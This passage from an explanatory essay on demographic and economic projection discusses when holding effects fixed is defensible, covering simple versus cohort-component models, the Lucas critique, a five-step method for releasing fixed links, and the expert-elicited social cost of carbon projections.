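Holding a small effect fixed can be more accurate than using a poor estimate of it. If the true feedback on births, f, is 0.1, something that directly prevents 10 births causes a total fall of 10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1. Ignoring the feedback gives 10, which is closer than the 14.3 from an estimate of f that is 0.2 too high or the 9.1 from one that is 0.2 too low. But nobody knows f in advance, so this argument supports holding the effect fixed only where there is some reason to think the true effect is small.

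### Simple and complex projections

In 1995 the journal *Mathematical Population Studies* devoted a special issue to whether complex population models forecast better than simple ones. A simple model extends past growth in a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. The cohort-component method counts as complex. A causal model adds outside influences, such as the number of jobs.

Dennis Ahlburg, a contributor to the special issue, thought there was too little evidence to decide. Stanley Smith (1997) disagreed in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models*. He listed seven studies comparing simple and complex models on total population, and the complex models were no more accurate in six of them. Three studies compared causal with non-causal models, and none found that the causal ones did better. In the special issue, John Long reported that projections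 assuming constant-percentage growth had been more accurate than the US Census Bureau's national projections in most comparisons.

The one exception was a 1981 study by Nathan Keyfitz, in which the UN's projections from the late 1950s were more accurate than extending each country's 1950–1955 growth rate. Much of that advantage disappeared when he instead extended the growth rates the UN had projected for 1955 to 1960.

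These results occur because most of the people in the final total are already alive over ten or twenty years, so growth changes slowly and almost any sensible method comes close to the actual population. Stanley Smith limited his conclusion to horizons of 5 to 20 years because there was little evidence for longer ones.

A projection can also get the total population right but the ages wrong. Long found the cohort-component method more accurate than a simple method for the numbers of people aged 15 to 19 and 60 to 64. Smith objected that the simple method used only a single year's growth, and suggested a better one that follows each cohort. If a county had 1,000 people aged 10 to 19 in one census and 900 aged 20 to 29 ten years later, the modeller assumes that nine-tenths of today's 10-to-19-year-olds will be there in another ten years. This method needs two censuses and no assumptions about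 death or migration rates.

Later work mostly supports simple methods. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 97 comparisons in 32 papers on forecasting of many kinds, and the balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026), which checks a forecast for Norway against outcomes from 2003 to 2023, shows a limit to this support. Migration was the hardest part to forecast, and beyond 20 years accuracy seems to worsen much faster for births than for deaths.

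Most of this debate is only indirectly about fixed effects. A cohort-component projection with a fixed fertility rate is complex but includes no feedback. Only the three comparisons with causal models test whether adding outside influences helps, and they cover short horizons, when those influences have had little time to act.

### Projections as a defence

A modeller can also defend a fixed assumption by saying that the result was never meant as a forecast. In April 1962, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a two-page paper in *Science*. Umpleby lists it in *Papers on World Population* with their original article and the letters that article prompted.

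Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's 1960 paper is partly defensible because its subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and the arithmetic is still correct. The growth rate has fallen since peaking at about 2.1 per cent in 1962, according to Golosovsky's *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), but this doesn't refute a conditional statement. But the 1960 paper also claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", a forecast that failed.

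Demographers have been uneasy about the distinction between projections and forecasts. Keyfitz observes in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* that official demographers protect themselves by calling their forecasts projections. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* describes projections as the "less accountable cousins" of forecasts. The contributors to the 1995 issue had little choice but to use the two words interchangeably, because nobody can test the accuracy of a projection without treating it as a forecast.

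Calling a result a projection is a fair defence when the result is an illustration, such as the UN's constant-fertility scenario. The defence is weak when a finance ministry uses the result to set pension contributions, because the ministry needs the assumption behind it to be likely.

### When a fixed relation breaks

The best-known argument against holding effects fixed comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 he argued that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment, whose effect depends on how long firms expect it to last.

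Payments for having children raise the same problem. Suppose a government offers a bonus for one year and births rise by 10 per cent, mostly because couples have babies earlier than they had planned. A modeller who treats that 10 per cent as the effect of a permanent bonus would raise fertility from 1.5 to 1.65 births per woman in all future years. After ten generations, the projected population would be 2.6 times as large as without the bonus, even though most of the original rise was a change in timing.

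Lucas's critique also counts against some flexible models. World3 lets births respond to income, but the relation it uses no longer holds. Economists who accept the critique try to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what technology can do. This is hard to do for births, because the belief that people need children for a fulfilled life has weakened within a decade.

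Holding effects fixed can also make a scenario contradict itself. In the Solow example, a workforce that shrinks instead of growing cuts the return on capital from about 6 to 4 per cent. A pension fund might plan for fewer workers but still assume a return of 6 per cent. Over 40 years, $100 grows to about $1,030 at 6 per cent but only $480 at 4 per cent, so the fund would project more than twice as much money as its own workforce assumption implies.

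Small errors compound over a long horizon, whether a modeller wrongly holds an effect fixed or wrongly releases it. A long horizon is often given as a reason to release fixed effects, but it does not show which choice is better. If fertility is 1.6 because of a feedback that the modeller left out, a projection at 1.5 is about 6 per cent too low after one generation and 28 per cent too low after five. A modeller who wrongly includes the feedback makes an error of similar size in the other direction.

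### Pensions in 2050 and people in 2200

How much these arguments matter depends on the question. For pensions in 2050, fertility can safely be held fixed. Everyone who will be over 65 then is already over 40. Of the 45 year groups who will be aged 20 to 64, only the four born from 2027 to 2030 are still to come. If births in those years fell 20 per cent short, the workforce would be 1.8 per cent smaller, and the eurozone would have 58 people over 65 for every 100 of working age instead of 57. Any feedback on births would have an even smaller effect.

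It is less reasonable to hold the pension age fixed. Raising it from 65 to 67 would lower the ratio to about 50 pensioners per 100 workers. Modelling births in great detail while leaving the pension age unchanged is therefore a poor use of effort.

By contrast, world population in 2200 depends almost entirely on fertility and the feedback on it, while the pension age has no direct effect on the number of people. O'Neill and colleagues note that uncertainty grows substantially beyond 30 to 40 years, because most of the people alive by then have not yet been born. Practically everyone alive in 2200 has yet to be born. The good record of simple methods extends only about twenty years, so it doesn't support using them for 2200.

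### Releasing one link at a time

A modeller can find out which fixed effects matter for a given question in five steps:

1. List every link that the scenario holds fixed, with its value, including the links set to zero.
2. Run the scenario and write its conclusion as a claim that a different number could overturn.
3. Release one link at a time, using the lowest and highest values that the evidence supports. If there is no evidence, find the value that would overturn the claim and judge whether it is plausible.
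4. Release the links that mattered together, because one may cancel another.
5. Report uncertainty about numbers separately from disagreement about how the world works.

In a simplified world, there are 130 million births a year until 2050 and the fertility rate is 1.5 from then on. Replacement level is 2.1, a generation is 30 years and everyone lives to 85. After 2050, births fall by 29 per cent with each generation, to 24 million a year in the last decades before 2200. The population in 2200 is everyone born since 2115, or 2.9 billion people. With replacement fertility it would be 11 billion.

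With every other link held fixed, total output in 2200 is 74 per cent lower than at replacement fertility, but income per person is only about 4 per cent lower. The scenario therefore supports the claims that world population in 2200 will be less than half its 2024 level and that people will be nearly as rich as they would have been with replacement fertility.

| What the scenario holds fixed | What happens when it is released | Change | Basis |
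|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility stays at 1.5 | It returns to 2.1 in 2110 | 5.6 billion people instead of 2.9 billion | Arithmetic of a delayed return, as in Spears and colleagues |
| Outcomes don't affect births | Feedback f between −0.25 and 0.1 | 3.9 to 2.5 billion people | 0.1 from Galiani and Sosa's model; −0.25 is a guess |
| Ideas grow at the same pace whatever the population | Fewer researchers find fewer ideas | Income per person a further 11% lower (β = 3) or 43% lower (β = 0) | Jones's formula |
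| Technology ignores scarce workers | Firms automate more | Output per worker about 8% higher by 2120; no estimate for 2200 | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| People retire at 65 | They retire at 69 | Pension tax of 18% instead of 25% | Pension formula, with pensions at 40% of wages |
| Emissions per person stay at 5 tonnes | They fall under current policies | Low fertility prevents only about 0.1°C of warming | Budolfson and colleagues |
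| Some tasks always need people | Machines can do every task | Total output needn't be lower | Jones and Tonetti |

The ideas row assumes that ideas are growing by 1 per cent a year in 2050 and that the number of researchers follows the size of the workforce.

The claim about population is robust, and only an eventual recovery in fertility clearly overturns it. Feedback alone would have to reach about −0.3 to do so, reversing nearly a quarter of the original fall in births. No study has measured feedback that strong at today's low fertility, but none has ruled it out over 150 years.

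The claim about income is much weaker because it depends on the link between people and ideas. The fourth step matters for this link because, if machines can do all research, the loss of ideas in the third row disappears. A modeller who let the two links vary separately would miss that connection.

The same two links illustrate the difference in the fifth step. β is a parameter in one model, and uncertainty about its value gives a range of 11 to 43 per cent. Whether research needs people at all is a disagreement about which model is right. Averaging "11 per cent lower" with "no lower" would give 5.5 per cent lower, which neither model predicts. It is better to give two results, each with its own range, and to say what would have to be true for each.

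### Combining statistics with expert judgement

When no data cover the period, a modeller has to rely partly on judgement. The most careful example is the set of projections to 2300 that Resources for the Future built for the social cost of carbon. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes these projections, which replaced the five scenarios used in earlier US government estimates. Those estimates treated the scenarios as equally likely and assumed that population and output growth would fall in a straight line to zero in 2300.

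For population, the team started from the extension of the UN's method that Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) describe in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, and asked nine demographers to review the first results. The reviewers agreed that the range for world fertility in 2300 was too narrow and suggested lowering its bottom end from 1.66 to 1.2 children per woman. The team then added random shifts that affect fertility everywhere at once.

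According to Population Connection, the reasoning behind the choice of 1.2 was that each generation would be about 40 per cent smaller than the last, and that humanity would plausibly act well before it approached extinction. The experts' judgement therefore included some feedback from population to births, which the statistical model lacks.

For economic growth, the team combined 2,000 statistical projections, based on data from 113 countries since 1900, with interviews of ten economists. Each economist first answered eleven questions to which the interviewers already knew the answers, so that the team could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. The economists' weight in the final projections rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2200, reaching about 41 per cent in 2100. This weighting changes only the probabilities of the statistical paths.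 The team dropped one economist's answers because they included the end of civilisation.

The interviewers also asked the economists to leave out the effects of further climate change. Holding this link fixed is reasonable because a later step subtracts climate damage, which would otherwise be counted twice. But several of the economists said they couldn't separate climate change from the other risks in their forecasts.

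Rennert and colleagues' treatment of population and income is harder to defend. They drew the two independently, so the range of possible incomes in 2300 is the same whether the population is 2.8 billion or 20.5 billion, the ends of their 90 per cent range. With Eden and Kuruc's central elasticity of 0.4, the larger world would be a little over twice as rich per person. Drawing the two independently sets the effect of population on ideas to zero, which is not a neutral assumption.

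Reguant (2021), commenting on the paper, found a related problem with asking separate groups of experts. Many of the growth experts expected breakthroughs in clean energy, which would combine fast growth with low emissions, but the emissions experts seemed to link faster growth with higher emissions, at least until 2050.

Reguant also pointed out that using the estimate could undermine the assumptions behind it. Suppose the experts expect deep cuts in emissions, so each extra tonne does less harm and the estimate comes out at $61, the paper's illustrative figure. A government that uses $61 to judge its rules will reject any measure that costs more than that per tonne. If the expected cuts need costlier measures, they won't happen, and the true damage per tonne will be higher than $61. She suggested running detailed energy models at the estimated price to see whether the expected cuts follow.

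This loop matters only if governments use the social cost of carbon. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis of its plan to repeal carbon limits on power plants without pricing the climate damage. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* describes a broader instruction to agencies to leave out such damage unless the law requires it.

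Researchers can ask experts how quantities are linked instead of asking about each one separately. Billari, Graziani and Melilli (2012), in *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions*, built a forecast for Italy by asking experts for their views conditional on particular scenarios. The same method could link population to income. An economist could give one range of incomes for a world of 3 billion people and another for a world of 20 billion, and the difference between the ranges would estimate the link that the carbon projections set to zero.
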